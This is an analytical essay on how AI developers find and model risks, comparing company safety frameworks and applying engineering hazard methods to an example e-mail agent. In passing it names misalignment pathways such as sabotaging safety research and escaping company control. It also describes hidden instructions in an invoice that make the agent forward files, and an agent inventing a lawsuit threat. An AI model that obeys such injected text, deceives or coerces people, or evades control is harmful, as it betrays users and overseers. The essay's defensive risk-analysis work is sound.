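The August report also addresses whether a list of pathways is complete. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a reader's guide on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic divides the expected harm from misalignment into three parts. The first is harm that no one intended and that comes through one of eight named pathways, which include sabotaging safety research, planting flaws to help future misaligned models, and escaping the company's control. The second is unintended harm through any other pathway, and the third is harm from misalignment that someone engineered on purpose. The overall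 estimate is the sum of the three, so it can be low only if the second part is also low.

Anthropic defends its threat modeling in about two pages, under the heading "Threat modeling is sufficient". The LessWrong guide describes the argument as unsatisfying and paraphrases it as "we tried our best to think of risk pathways". That criticism seems right as far as it goes. Effort is evidence of completeness only if readers can see what it involved: how many people took part, what they knew, which methods they used and whether the last few sessions still produced anything new. But Anthropic does include a separate term for the unlisted pathways and defends a claim about it. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks contain no equivalent claim for readers to criticise.

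### How the severity bar shapes the list

Cyberattacks are the most striking omission from Anthropic's three core threat models. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all list cyberattacks. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls the omission odd, but accepts that there is an argument that cyberattacks are not catastrophic enough on their own. Much of the disagreement comes from different views of how severe a harm must be before a company counts it.

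| Source | Harm that counts |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Death or grave injury of thousands, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | The most severe harms, such as existential threats or destabilised global systems |
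| Frontier Model Forum | Severe harm to many people, or tens of billions of dollars in damage |

A cyberattack that shut down payment systems for a week and cost $300 billion would easily meet both of OpenAI's thresholds. It would meet Anthropic's only if a week without payments counted as a "fundamental destabilization of global systems", which reasonable people could dispute. Anthropic addresses the lower legal thresholds in separate compliance documents, so a risk missing from its policy may still get attention elsewhere in the company. But outsiders have to work out the reason for the omission themselves.

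### Google DeepMind, Meta and Cohere

Google DeepMind's framework does not include the internal risk lists that its staff use. According to the framework, the company chose its four risk areas because it determined "based on early research" that significant or severe risks might be most likely to arise in them. In a 2025 comparison of companies' frameworks, the Future of Life Institute noted that Google DeepMind gave no formal method for reaching that conclusion. The company expanded its description of risk management in April 2026, but it still bases the explanation on "early research" and does not specify which research or what else it considered.

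By the institute's account, Meta's staff start by defining a catastrophic outcome, then map the causal pathways that could produce it and look for scenarios that would be enough to bring it about. Meta also holds workshops with outside experts to find new catastrophic outcomes or scenarios, and it designs new assessments if they find any. Of the companies discussed here, Meta comes closest to describing a search for risks. The quality of that search would depend on details such as who attends the workshops. Virologists and security researchers, for example, will probably propose more biological and cyber scenarios, which are areas Meta already covers.

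Cohere, which came last in SaferAI's ranking, is unusual in explaining why it excludes certain risks, namely nuclear and radiological risks, autonomy and self-replication. Stelling and colleagues quote its explanation that studies of how likely these capabilities are to arise and cause harm are "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency". Cohere adds that they often lack clear threat models or developed methods for testing them.

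Cohere's criticism fairly describes much of the research on dangerous autonomy, but it is a poor reason to exclude the risk, because weak studies leave the size of a risk uncertain and don't show that it is small. OpenAI made a similar judgement about autonomous replication, that the threat models were not yet mature enough, but put it on a research list and promised to work on it. Cohere could have made the better argument that its models are less capable than the leading ones, so dangerous autonomy would probably appear elsewhere first. Readers could also have used that argument to work out when Cohere should revisit the decision.

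### What the assessors found

Few companies are as open as Cohere about the risks they exclude. Nine of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed monitor between two and four risk areas, and most don't explain why they chose those and not others. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 score above 10% for justifying exclusions. OpenAI and Meta lose marks because they publish criteria without showing why excluded risks, such as persuasion, don't meet them.

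The frameworks score 0 to 10% for finding unknown risks because they contain so little on the subject. Amazon and G42 suggest that red-teaming may reveal new risks, and NVIDIA says that it may test for "emerging risks", but none of them describes a process for discovering kinds of danger that aren't already on the list. Scores are just as low for feeding red-teaming results back into risk models, which means that companies have no documented way to change what they look for next, even after a surprising discovery.

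Stelling and colleagues report finding no alternative processes for identifying new risks at any company, but the Future of Life Institute describes Meta's expert workshops as such a process. The criterion is mainly about open-ended red-teaming, which is different from a discussion among experts, but Meta still seems to deserve a slightly higher score. One company's workshops don't change the broader finding that such processes are not common practice.

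According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic left persuasion out of version 2.2 of its policy, the version SaferAI scored, because experts it consulted thought the capability was not well enough understood. Anthropic also listed its sources, including commissioned research and expert forecasters. The newer requirement to publish criteria might raise Anthropic's score for justifying exclusions, but it would do little to help find unknown risks.

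### Capability, access and use

Most entries on each list are things a model can do. Danger can also come from what the model tends to do, the tools and permissions people give it, and how much they rely on it. The EU's code of practice separates these into capabilities, propensities and affordances (things a model's setting allows it to do).

Suppose two hospital groups buy the same model. One uses it to draft letters, which doctors read before signing. The other lets it change drug orders in forty hospitals, and after a few months without obvious problems the staff stop checking. The model would get the same score on any capability test in both groups. In the second, one systematic error could reach thousands of patients before anybody noticed, and that error would cross none of the thresholds for weapons, hacking or automated research.

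Google DeepMind says it considers propensities and affordances when it identifies risks. But it defines its critical levels as the minimal set of capabilities a model needs to cause severe harm, so most of that information doesn't affect its thresholds. OpenAI considers the deployment setting when it chooses safeguards, and it may reassess a model after a major change such as releasing the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. In both cases, the company mainly considers how people might access a capability it already tracks.

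There are a few exceptions. Anthropic heads its table "Capability or usage threshold", and its entry on misalignment applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have at least "moderate" capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. An unchanged model could therefore cross this threshold because a company gave it more access. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, xAI's framework groups some risks by propensity, such as a tendency to deceive users.

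Emphasizing capability is practical because a developer can test a model's abilities before release, and the results apply to every customer. The developer can't foresee everything that thousands of businesses will connect the model to, but it can anticipate some settings, such as hospitals, banks and its own research laboratory, and it learns about others once customers start using the product. It could add these settings to a list of candidate risks even where no capability threshold would make sense.

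### The case for a short list

The Frontier Model Forum argues that safety frameworks should cover only selected risks because they involve drastic measures, including a halt to development, that make sense only for extreme dangers. Nuclear energy, finance and national security all separate the risks that ordinary management can handle from those that need exceptional precautions. The forum also argues that developers have to set priorities because a general-purpose model has far more possible misuses than a reactor, and that they have little past evidence to keep their worries from becoming "overly speculative". It adds that governments broadly agree about extreme risks, whereas views on other harms vary more between cultures.

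The argument about resources is persuasive, even though the forum represents the companies that have to carry out these measures and so has an interest in keeping the list manageable. A company with 20 specialists and four tracked risks can put five people on each. With 40 risks, it would have one specialist for every two risks, and its tests for biological weapons would probably get worse.

However, this is a reason to limit how many risks receive the full treatment, and only a weak reason to limit how many a company looks at first. A group of experts might screen a candidate risk in a day or two, while building and running good tests for it can take months. The forum describes a similar order of work. Analysts start from a catastrophe and ask how AI might contribute to it, or start from a capability and ask where it might lead, using forecasts, surveys, simulated crises and comparisons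 with older technologies. The forum then recommends using its four features to decide whether a newly identified risk belongs in a framework. It also reports that only "some developers" research unknown or emerging risks.

In 2023 OpenAI offered what may be a better argument for a short list. It described its categories as the minimal set of "tripwires" for any catastrophic scenario it could reasonably envision. If a hundred scenarios each depended on one of four abilities, a company could cover them all by tracking those four. But this only works if the company has searched widely for scenarios, and outsiders can't check OpenAI's list because it published the tripwires without the scenarios.

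A company could keep its short list and publish a record of its search for risks, which could use methods other industries have developed for the purpose, such as structured hazard analysis. For each risk considered, the record would give the decision, the criterion the risk failed to meet and the evidence that would reopen the question. For example, OpenAI might record that it judged the direct harm from persuasion too small in April 2025 and would reconsider if a trial showed a model changing how large numbers of people vote. Some entries would be too dangerous to publish, and others would worry lawyers. Anthropic already redacts its Risk Reports for such reasons while giving fuller versions to staff, and a company could treat this record the same way. Outsiders could then look for risks the company had missed without having to guess which ones it had already considered.

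## Structured methods for finding hazards

Engineers have used structured methods to look for hazards since the 1940s. Most need only a description of the system, a group of people who know it, and a few hours or days. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) reviewed more than 100 techniques, drawing on finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories, and picked ten for companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). They expected risk managers in other industries to find the selection obvious. They warned that the ten would not be enough for catastrophic risks from AI, but thought companies should at least take the easy step of using them.

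The methods differ mainly in where the team starts, which can be a list of known risks, the steps of a job, a harm, the people in charge, the system's abilities or the running system. The choice matters because people tend to find the hazards most closely related to their starting point.

### An e-mail agent for small firms

Suppose a developer sells a general-purpose model to small firms as an office agent. A firm connects the agent to its email account, customer list and bookkeeping files. The agent reads incoming messages, sends replies in the firm's name, and writes and runs code, for instance to add up a month's sales or collect prices from suppliers' websites. The firm's owner gives it jobs in plain English and can pause it at any time. The developer takes a payment card from each new customer, blocks plainly criminal requests and keeps logs. It has also tested how much the model can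 help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI research, and the results are below every threshold in its safety framework.

One of the agent's regular jobs is chasing late payments. It lists the overdue invoices, writes a reminder to each customer, sends it and records the reply.

### Taxonomies

The quickest way to begin is to read a taxonomy, which is a list of risks people have already identified, sorted into categories. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) built one at MIT, *The AI Risk Repository*, by screening nearly 8,000 records and asking experts for more. By March 2026 they had collected 1,725 risks from 74 documents. They sort each risk by cause (whether a person or an AI system brings it about, whether they do so on purpose, and whether it happens before or after release) and by kind of harm, in seven domains such as privacy, misinformation and malicious use.

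A team with a new product goes through the categories one at a time, asks whether the product could cause that kind of harm, and writes down how it could or why it couldn't. For the e-mail agent, the team would have entries for "Fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation" and "Overreliance and unsafe use" within minutes. The team ends up with a list of candidate risks and a reason for each category it excluded.

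A taxonomy can also help a team find risks that nobody has listed. Koessler and Schuett describe how Google DeepMind researchers made a table of accidents from misaligned AI, with technical causes along one side and routes to catastrophe along the other. Some cells were empty, so the researchers knew which combinations the literature had not covered.

A risk category doesn't describe how harm would occur. "Fraud", for example, doesn't specify who would commit it, against whom or with which product feature. The risks a classification covers also depend on what interested earlier authors. Only 7% of the documents in the MIT collection mention risks from interactions between AI systems, which is a serious omission when assessing an agent that may soon be writing to other firms' agents. Koessler and Schuett therefore recommend that a company keep at least two different classifications of catastrophic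 risks and revise them regularly, for example every three or six months.

### Guidewords: HAZOP and SWIFT

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team divides a system into parts, and a facilitator applies a fixed set of words, such as "no", "more" and "less", to each part. In the ammonia warehouse, if the facilitator applied "more" to the pressure in a pipe, the team would ask what could raise the pressure, what would happen next and what would stop it. The team records each deviation on a worksheet with its causes and effects.

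The structured what-if technique (SWIFT) is a looser and faster relative. The facilitator goes through the steps of a process asking "what if" questions, with prompts about matters such as timing and amount. For the agent's late-payment job, the questions might go like this:

- What if the list of overdue invoices is out of date? The agent sends stern reminders to customers who have already paid.
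- What if it sends too many messages? A mistake in its code sends one customer 400 reminders overnight.
- What if a message goes to the wrong person? A stranger learns that the customer is in debt.

Each answer is specific enough to act on. The developer could cap the number of messages to any one recipient, for example.

But all of these questions are about how the job could depart from the plan. If a criminal gives the agent its jobs, every step can go as planned and still do harm. A team could think to ask "what if the customer is a criminal?", but nothing in the steps of the job would prompt it to. The team will also tend to overlook anything missing from its description of the process.

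### Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) uses a similar map of steps. For each step the team lists the ways it could fail, with the causes and effects, and then scores each failure. According to the *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy*, which covers 62 studies of cancer treatment, the usual score is

risk priority number = occurrence × severity × detectability

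where a high detectability score means that the failure is hard to notice. The team sets a cut-off and deals with every failure above it.

Suppose the agent's developer scores each factor from 1 to 5. Sending a reminder to the wrong address might get 3 for occurrence, 3 for severity and 4 for detectability, which multiply to 36. If the cut-off is 30, the developer has to address this failure.

Multiplying the scores can be misleading, though. A spelling mistake in a reminder might score 5 × 1 × 2 = 10, because it happens all the time but hardly matters. If the agent's code deleted the firm's only customer list, that might also score 1 × 5 × 2 = 10, because it would be rare but very serious. Both would fall below the cut-off, although most owners would care far more about losing the customer list.

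FMEA also considers failures one at a time, so it is poor at finding harm that comes from several small problems together, or from a system that works perfectly. Koessler and Schuett left both FMEA and HAZOP out of their selection because engineers developed these methods to check hardware, and they may be too simple for catastrophes with many interacting causes. That concern is reasonable for a war that AI helps to start, but less so for an agent's routine office work, where many failures happen at an identifiable step.

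### Fishbone diagrams

To make a fishbone diagram, a team starts by writing the harm at the head of a fish-shaped drawing. It labels the bones with categories of cause, such as people, equipment, methods and management, then keeps asking "why?" about each category until the answers stop being useful.

For the agent, the head might be "a customer's private file leaves the firm". Under "people", the team might write that the owner gave the agent access to every folder. The team then asks why, and finds that the set-up screen offers "allow all" as the default. It asks why again, and finds that the developer wanted fewer support calls. The team can remove the default by changing one screen, and it would probably not have found this cause by studying the model.

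Koessler and Schuett recommend the fishbone method because it is simple and, unlike most of the others, works backwards from an outcome to its causes. They suggest using it before a company tests a dangerous model, to look for moments when nobody is checking what the model does, such as a change of shift. Its main limitation is that causes run in straight lines towards the head, so it can't represent a loop, such as two companies that each cut their testing time because the other did. A team that forgets a category will also miss the causes that belong in it.

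### System-theoretic process analysis

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is based on the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's proposal, made in the early 2000s, that safety depends on how people, machines and organisations control one another, so an accident can happen even when no single part has broken. In an aviation example from Koessler and Schuett's review, the automatic brakes fail to slow the plane and the flight crew does not brake by hand. The automatic brakes might fail because the wheel-speed signal briefly drops to zero, which gives their controllers a false reading.

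Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, describe four steps, which a team could apply to the e-mail agent as follows.

1. The team names the losses it wants to prevent, the boundary of the system and the dangerous states within it. One loss is that people outside the firm are cheated of money. A dangerous state is that the agent is sending messages that nobody responsible would approve.
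2. It draws who controls what. The developer controls the agent through filters and account suspensions, and the owner controls it through instructions and the pause button. Arrows in the other direction show what each of them learns. The developer gets logs, and the owner gets a daily summary.
3. It asks how each control action could be unsafe: by being absent, by being wrong in the circumstances, by coming at the wrong time, or by lasting too long or stopping too soon. The owner might fail to pause the agent while it is making false claims. The developer might suspend an account three days after the first complaint.
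4. It looks for the reasons. The owner doesn't pause the agent because the summary gives the number of messages and not their content. The developer is slow because people who receive a bad message complain to the firm, or to nobody.

The team then turns these reasons into requirements. The summary must include sample messages, and every message must carry an address for complaints to the developer. Testing the model's abilities would not have led the team to either requirement.

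STPA takes longer to learn and carry out than the simpler methods. It also produces no estimate of likelihood, as *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) points out in comparing it with FMEA, so the team needs another way to decide which hazards to deal with first. Its first step is harder for AI than for aircraft because, as Rismani and colleagues observe, people disagree about which effects of an AI system count as harm, whereas everyone agrees that a plane should not crash. STPA's inventors claim that it finds more causes of accidents than other methods. Koessler and Schuett report that this claim is still contested and that STPA may find different causes rather than additional ones, which would still be a good reason to use it alongside another method.

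### Aspect-oriented hazard analysis

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) presents a method designed for general-purpose AI. The assessment team starts from four kinds of "aspect": the system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, its affordances (such as tools and access) and the parts of life where harm could occur. Each kind divides into narrower groups, down to individual example hazards, and the team is expected to add its own.

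It then examines each aspect in three ways. Bottleneck analysis examines what would become possible if that aspect were as strong as it could plausibly be and everything else stayed the same. Competence-incompetence analysis covers the harm that could follow if the system did something badly or did it very well. The third analysis covers what two aspects could do together that neither could do alone.

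If the agent writes persuasive messages badly, it might promise a refund that the firm doesn't offer. If it writes them very well, it might talk people into sending money to someone they shouldn't. The danger grows when the team combines this ability with the ability to run code. The code could collect the names of people who pay invoices at 10,000 companies and look up each company's real suppliers. The agent could then write to each person in a supplier's name, saying that the supplier's bank account has changed. It would answer any questions politely and correctly.

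A criminal could sign up as a small firm with a stolen card and use the agent for a week to deceive thousands of people with messages tailored to each. This hazard is scaled fraud. A human fraudster could write the same messages, but only a few a day. The agent would not have malfunctioned, each message would resemble ordinary business mail, and the model would still be below every threshold in the developer's framework.

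Wisakanto and colleagues identify a similar hazard by taking "phishing" from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking techniques, and asking what an AI-driven version would involve. They also describe an attacker who plants a document containing hidden instructions among the material an AI system reads, so that the system later forwards private data. Any invoice the e-mail agent receives could be such a document.

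The method produces a set of hazards, each with a described path to harm, and a record of the team's assumptions and its reasons for ending the analysis of each aspect. It gives up depth for breadth, on the principle that "a mediocre answer to the right question" is often more useful than an excellent answer to the wrong one. It depends heavily on the assessors' knowledge because they must supply most of the detail. Wisakanto and colleagues report favourable comments from expert reviewers, but their tool was still in its first user tests, and they left studies of its hazard coverage for future work.

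### Three lists for one agent

| Hazard | SWIFT | STPA | Aspect-oriented analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coding mistake sends one customer 400 reminders | Yes | | |
| A misdirected reminder reveals a customer's debt | Yes | | |
| The owner sees only totals and does not notice false claims | | Yes | |
| People who receive bad messages cannot reach the developer | | Yes | |
| Hidden instructions in an invoice make the agent forward files | | Yes | Yes |
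| A criminal uses the agent for scaled fraud | | | Yes |

STPA gets a second "yes" for the hidden instructions because its fourth step includes checking whether a controller could receive false input. The table is only an illustration, since a real team might find any of these hazards with any method. But the hazards need different remedies, so if the developer had used only SWIFT, it would have fixed two embarrassing faults and still released an agent that was very useful to criminals.

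### Open-ended red-teaming

Open-ended red-teaming needs a working agent, whereas the methods so far work from a description and can be used before the agent exists. The developer gives testers the agent with the same tools and access that customers would have, and asks them to find dangers nobody has listed. A former fraud investigator might spend two days trying to make money dishonestly with the agent, while a tester running an ordinary test might check whether it refuses to write a phishing e-mail.

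The testers write down anything that surprises them, try to reproduce it and group similar findings. The developer then decides which findings to add to its list of risks and test for regularly. For example, a tester might tell the agent to "make sure this client pays by Friday" and find that it threatens the client with an invented lawsuit. People discussing risks in a meeting might never think of this, because it comes from how the model tends to behave.

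Red-teaming, like other tests of a model, can miss a danger that doesn't appear during testing. Wisakanto and colleagues add that testers don't cover the possible dangers systematically. Open-ended testing avoids a fixed list but makes coverage worse, since each tester follows their own interests. A two-day session also won't reveal a harm that builds up over months, as when an owner gradually stops reading the summaries.

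A developer can reduce some of these problems by choosing testers with different backgrounds and telling them which hazards other methods have already found. The testers can then spend less time rediscovering known hazards and more on parts of the system that nobody has examined.

### Incident databases and monitoring after release

Public collections such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor record things that have already gone wrong. A team searches them for incidents involving products like its own, works out what caused each one and asks whether it could happen again. These hazards are easy to take seriously because they have already harmed someone.

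The collections are a biased sample. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, explain that many depend on voluntary reports, so they may contain the events that got the most attention rather than the most likely or most serious ones. They also omit harms that have not yet occurred.

After release, a company can monitor how its product is used. Ziosi and colleagues distinguish data on where customers have deployed a model, data on what people do with it, and reports of its effects. The e-mail agent's developer has plenty of data on what people do with the agent, and might notice that a firm with two employees is writing to 3,000 strangers a day. It has far fewer reports of effects, because the victims of fraud are not its customers and may not know that an AI system wrote to them. The complaints address from the STPA exercise would help,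 at least for messages from honest firms, but a criminal would tell the agent to leave it out unless the developer added it automatically.

Monitoring identifies a hazard only after some of the harm has happened. This may be tolerable for misdirected reminders, but it makes monitoring poorly suited to hazards as severe as an engineered epidemic.

### How much a single workshop misses

*Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) reports an unusually direct test of these methods. The researchers ran two workshops on the same day for a London service that monitors patients on the blood thinner warfarin. One group of five used SWIFT, and another five with matching jobs used a health care version of FMEA (HFMEA). Both groups worked from the same diagram of the service's tasks and had the same facilitators.

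| | SWIFT group | HFMEA group |
|---|---|---|
| Length of workshop | 2 hours | 6 hours |
| Risks found | 61 | 72 |
| Full match on the other list | 17 | 16 |
| Partial match | 11 | 14 |
| No match | 33 | 42 |

The numbers of matches differ slightly because one group sometimes split a risk that the other had listed as a single item. More than half of the risks on each list had no match on the other. The HFMEA group gave the highest rating to 12 of the risks it wanted to analyse further. None of these 12 had a full match on the SWIFT list, and seven had no match at all.

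Potts and colleagues used the overlap to estimate the total number of risks, with a method that biologists use to count animals. If you catch and mark some fish, put them back and catch another batch, the share of marked fish in the second batch indicates how much of the population you caught the first time. If partial matches count as half, the HFMEA group found about 37% of the risks on the SWIFT list. If it also found 37% of all the risks, its 72 risks imply a total of about 195, or 190 after a correction for small samples. Together the two groups found roughly 110 different risks, so neither would have found the other 80 or so.

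That estimate is rough because it assumes that every risk was equally easy to find and that the groups searched independently. Some risks are obvious to everyone, which increases the overlap between the two lists and makes the estimated total too low. If the two methods led people to different kinds of risk, the estimate would be too high.

The larger problem was that the diagram covered only the work under the service's direct control, and both groups largely stayed within it. Earlier investigations of real incidents had strongly indicated that the most serious risks arose when patients moved between services, for instance between the clinic and their family doctor. Both lists mostly omitted these risks. Neither group mentioned hygiene or the handling of needles, although the clinics take blood. Someone in the HFMEA group asked whether patients understood their treatment, which earlier work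 had identified as a central safety issue, but the group left it off the final list because it didn't fit the structure of the exercise.

The study was small. Participants were new to the methods, and the HFMEA was shorter than experts often recommend, so a longer one might have found more. The study also can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the people using it. Potts and colleagues cite an earlier trial in which two groups used FMEA on the same process and agreed on only a small number of risks, so the people probably matter a lot. The cause makes little difference to a company deciding how much to rely on one workshop, because the workshop will find only a sample of the hazards in either case.

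An incomplete list of hazards can still be valuable. *Prospective methods for identifying perioperative risk‐assessment methods for patient safety*, a review of research on surgery, describes a study in which groups using SWIFT identified 102 risks. The groups judged that their top 20 recommendations covered about 75% of the total estimated risk. They could estimate only the risks they knew about, but the result suggests that a hospital may be able to make patients much safer without a complete list.

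### Trials on machine learning

Several researchers have tried these methods on AI systems. For *Beyond the ML Model* (2023), the lead researcher carried out three FMEAs and three STPAs of how developers build text-to-image models. Each took 10 to 12 hours, excluding the time other team members spent on feedback.

Rismani and colleagues later applied STPA to three systems: a simple statistical model that warns doctors of blood infections in premature babies, a learning algorithm that sets insulin doses, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. They found that the basic steps still applied but needed changes, because some models are opaque, act with little supervision or produce complex outputs. Gathering the information took much longer than one might expect from the analyses in the earlier work. For the insulin system, the lead author met with two researchers every month for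 eight months.

*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) introduces DeepSTPA, a modified version of the method that adds data collection and model training to the control diagram and also examines individual layers of the model. Including these stages helps because a diagram of the finished product would leave out a mistake in the training data. One of the paper's case studies is an emergency braking system that uses machine learning.

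These trials show that people can use the methods on AI to find hazards and derive requirements. They are weaker evidence than the warfarin study, which counted what each method found and missed. Rismani and colleagues, for instance, identified the benefits they describe largely by reflecting on their own analyses. An AI company could help by having two teams separately search the same product for hazards and publishing the overlap in what they found.

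### The objection that AI systems have no boundary

Engineers developed most of the older methods for systems with clear limits and predictable behaviour. Ziosi and colleagues argue that these methods are harder to apply to frontier AI because it is complex, has no single purpose and interacts with the world in nonlinear ways.

The objection is strong for a model alone but weaker for a product. The e-mail agent has particular tools, users and permissions, and a team can draw a useful diagram of them in a morning. Developers choose many such settings, so they could analyse each one before launch. Koessler and Schuett also wrote in 2023 that companies should reconsider the hardware methods if AI systems became part of critical infrastructure, or if companies used one AI system to keep another in check. Those conditions are easier to imagine with agents that act on their own than they were with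 the chatbots of 2023.

The remaining harms come from the combined effects of many products and companies. For competition between developers, Koessler and Schuett suggest causal mapping, in which a group draws events on a board, connects them with arrows and looks for loops. This method can represent a race but can't establish how likely one is.

### False completeness and unknown risks

A long, tidy list can make a company overconfident. Ziosi and colleagues raise this concern about taxonomies, and Potts and colleagues warn that a method's structure may lead people to trust its results too much. An executive who sees 1,725 risks in a database may reasonably assume that the list is complete. But without such a list, a company that now tracks three or four risks would usually rely on a shorter one that is also incomplete.

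The better reply is to estimate how many hazards are missing. Suppose two teams examine the e-mail agent independently. One finds 40 hazards, the other finds 50, and 20 are on both lists. By the simplest version of the fish calculation, the total is 40 × 50 ÷ 20 = 100. Together the teams have found 70 hazards, so the developer should assume that about 30 are still missing. If 40 hazards were on both lists, the estimated total would be 50, and the developer could be more confident that it had found most of what such teams can find.

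That last condition matters because two teams with the same training and the same diagram will miss the same things. No calculation from their lists can reveal a hazard that neither could have recognised. Wisakanto and colleagues say their method can find risks that people understand but have overlooked, and risks that people can foresee but do not yet understand. For dangers outside both groups, they recommend repeated assessment and a generous safety margin. Even a company that has searched well therefore needs safeguards that work against a wide range of problems, such as the ability to suspend an agent quickly.

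### Combining methods and searching again

Koessler and Schuett advise using several methods together, as do Potts and colleagues. At the warfarin service, for example, investigations of past incidents had revealed the danger of moving patients between services, which the workshops missed, while the workshops identified risks that had not yet led to an incident. Even in medicine, few people follow this advice. Of the 62 studies in the radiation therapy review, 49 used a single method and 12 used two.

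The agent's developer could begin with a taxonomy and a SWIFT session, which might take a day. It could then use aspect-oriented analysis to look for harm from things the agent does well, and save STPA for the parts where several people share control. It would start open-ended red-teaming once it had a working version. The developer should also involve people with different backgrounds, because a small-business owner, a fraud investigator and someone who answers customer complaints would each know things that its engineers don't.

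Potts and colleagues suggest recording every concern that falls outside the scope of an exercise and reviewing it regularly, instead of rejecting it. That would have kept the point about patients' understanding from being lost. The developer should also search for hazards again whenever the product changes in a way that alters the answers. If the developer lets the agent make bank payments, the earlier analysis of hidden instructions in invoices is immediately out of date, even though the model is the same.

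Repeated searches take up experts' time, so companies will want AI systems to do some of the work. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a tool that uses a language model to help write hazard analyses. The hazards include someone tampering with the system description to steer the analysis, two parts of one analysis silently coming from different versions of the model, and the tool emailing a report that still contains errors. The researchers derived 29 principles and tied each to a specific check in the software. If a developer used its own model to look for hazards in that same model, the search might share the model's blind spots. It would be safer to treat the model's list as one more team's work and compare it with a list that people had made without the model.

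## Scenario analysis and risk models

After a team lists hazards, it has to work out how each one could hurt somebody. One team member might read the e-mail agent's entry "a criminal uses the agent for scaled fraud" and picture a teenager sending clumsy messages, while another pictures an organised gang emptying a company's bank account. They need to agree on what they are trying to stop before they can choose a safeguard.

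Frontier AI companies need at least one risk scenario, and usually several. A risk model combines them, sets out their causes and steps, and, where possible, includes how likely each scenario is and how much harm it would cause.

### From hazard to scenario

A well-formed scenario, according to Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, names the hazard or threat that starts it, the conditions that have to hold, the events in causal order, the barriers that might stop them and the final harm. When the danger is misuse, the team also has to say who the attacker is and how they get access. The fraud hazard might become this:

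| Part | In the fraud scenario |
|---|---|
| Actor | Three people who have committed invoice fraud before but can't program |
| Access | An ordinary customer account, opened with a stolen card |
| Steps | The agent finds people who pay invoices, writes to them in a supplier's name and answers their questions |
| Point of harm | A firm sends money to the criminals' account |
| Existing barriers | The developer's sign-up checks and monitoring; the firm's own payment rules; the bank's checks |

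Other people can now correct the details. A fraud investigator might say that groups like this rarely struggle to write a convincing message and usually fail when they try to move the money. If so, a model that writes better messages would add less risk than the developer feared.

The choice of actor matters especially because a model that helps a novice a great deal may not help an intelligence service at all, so the same test score can mean very different levels of risk. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) recommends that companies state what tools, skills and resources an attack requires and how capable the attackers are, from novices to advanced groups. To identify the worst outcomes, analysts can study precedents such as NotPetya, malware that caused enormous damage to companies worldwide in 2017.

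A company can't write a detailed scenario for every risk. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, sort cyberattacks by actor, target and type of attack, and their example lists give 560 combinations. They remove the unrealistic ones, such as a hobbyist attacking a well-guarded defence site, and prioritise attacks that have been common and that AI could make noticeably worse. They acknowledge that this favours familiar attacks. An AI agent that attacks self-driving cars with a new kind of worm would probably not make the list. They consider that acceptable for a 12-month forecast, because entirely new attacks are probably a small part of the risk over that period, but it would be a poor assumption for a longer forecast.

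### Fault trees, event trees and bow-ties

The fraud scenario is a single line of events, but most harms can come about in several ways, which engineers keep track of with tree diagrams. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the first large study to use fault trees and event trees to estimate the chance of a catastrophic reactor failure. Campos and colleagues note that nuclear power and aviation still combine the two, and they recommend similar methods for AI.

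A fault tree starts from the harm and works backwards. Suppose the harm is that a firm pays a criminal's invoice. This happens only if a convincing request reaches the firm and nobody there checks the new bank details, so the tree joins these two events with an AND gate. The request could come from an account the criminal opened or from an honest supplier's agent that has followed hidden instructions in a document, so the tree joins these two sources with an OR gate.

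If the events are independent, the analyst multiplies the probabilities at an AND gate. At an OR gate, the probability that at least one of two events happens is

1 − (1 − p)(1 − q)

so sources with probabilities of 10% and 5% give 14.5%.

Even without numbers, the analyst can use the tree to find the smallest combinations of failures that would cause the harm. The two here are a criminal account with no check at the firm and a hijacked agent with no check at the firm. Better sign-up checks would address only the first, while a prompt to telephone the supplier about any change of bank details would help with both.

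An event tree runs forwards from one event and splits at each safeguard according to whether it works. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 criminals try to open accounts with the agent's developer. The sign-up check stops 50. Monitoring catches 60% of the rest, or 30, before anybody pays them, and the last 20 carry on. Together, the safeguards stop 80% of the criminals. The developer could add branches for accounts that it suspends after an hour, a day or a week, since the losses would differ.

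A bow-tie diagram has a fault tree to the left of a central event and an event tree to the right, which makes it easy to compare the barriers that prevent the event with those that limit the damage afterwards. In an example from Touzet and colleagues, the central event is people losing effective control of a powerful AI agent. The barriers on the left are red-teaming, limits on computing power and tools for inspecting the model's inner workings, and those on the right are internationally coordinated shutdown procedures and incident response plans. If a company drew this diagram for its own models and had little to put on the right, it would know to work next on ways to limit the damage.

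### Bayesian networks

The event tree's 80% figure depends on the assumption that monitoring is equally likely to catch every criminal, including those who have got past the sign-up check.

Suppose half of the 100 criminals are clumsy and half are skilled. The check stops 90% of the clumsy ones and 10% of the skilled ones. Monitoring would catch 90% of the clumsy ones and 30% of the skilled ones. Across all 100, the average rates are still 50% and 60%.

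| | Clumsy | Skilled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try to open an account | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Get past the sign-up check | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Also escape monitoring | 0.5 | 31.5 | 32 |

Now 32 criminals get through instead of 20. The check has already removed most of the people monitoring would have caught, so the two safeguards overlap.
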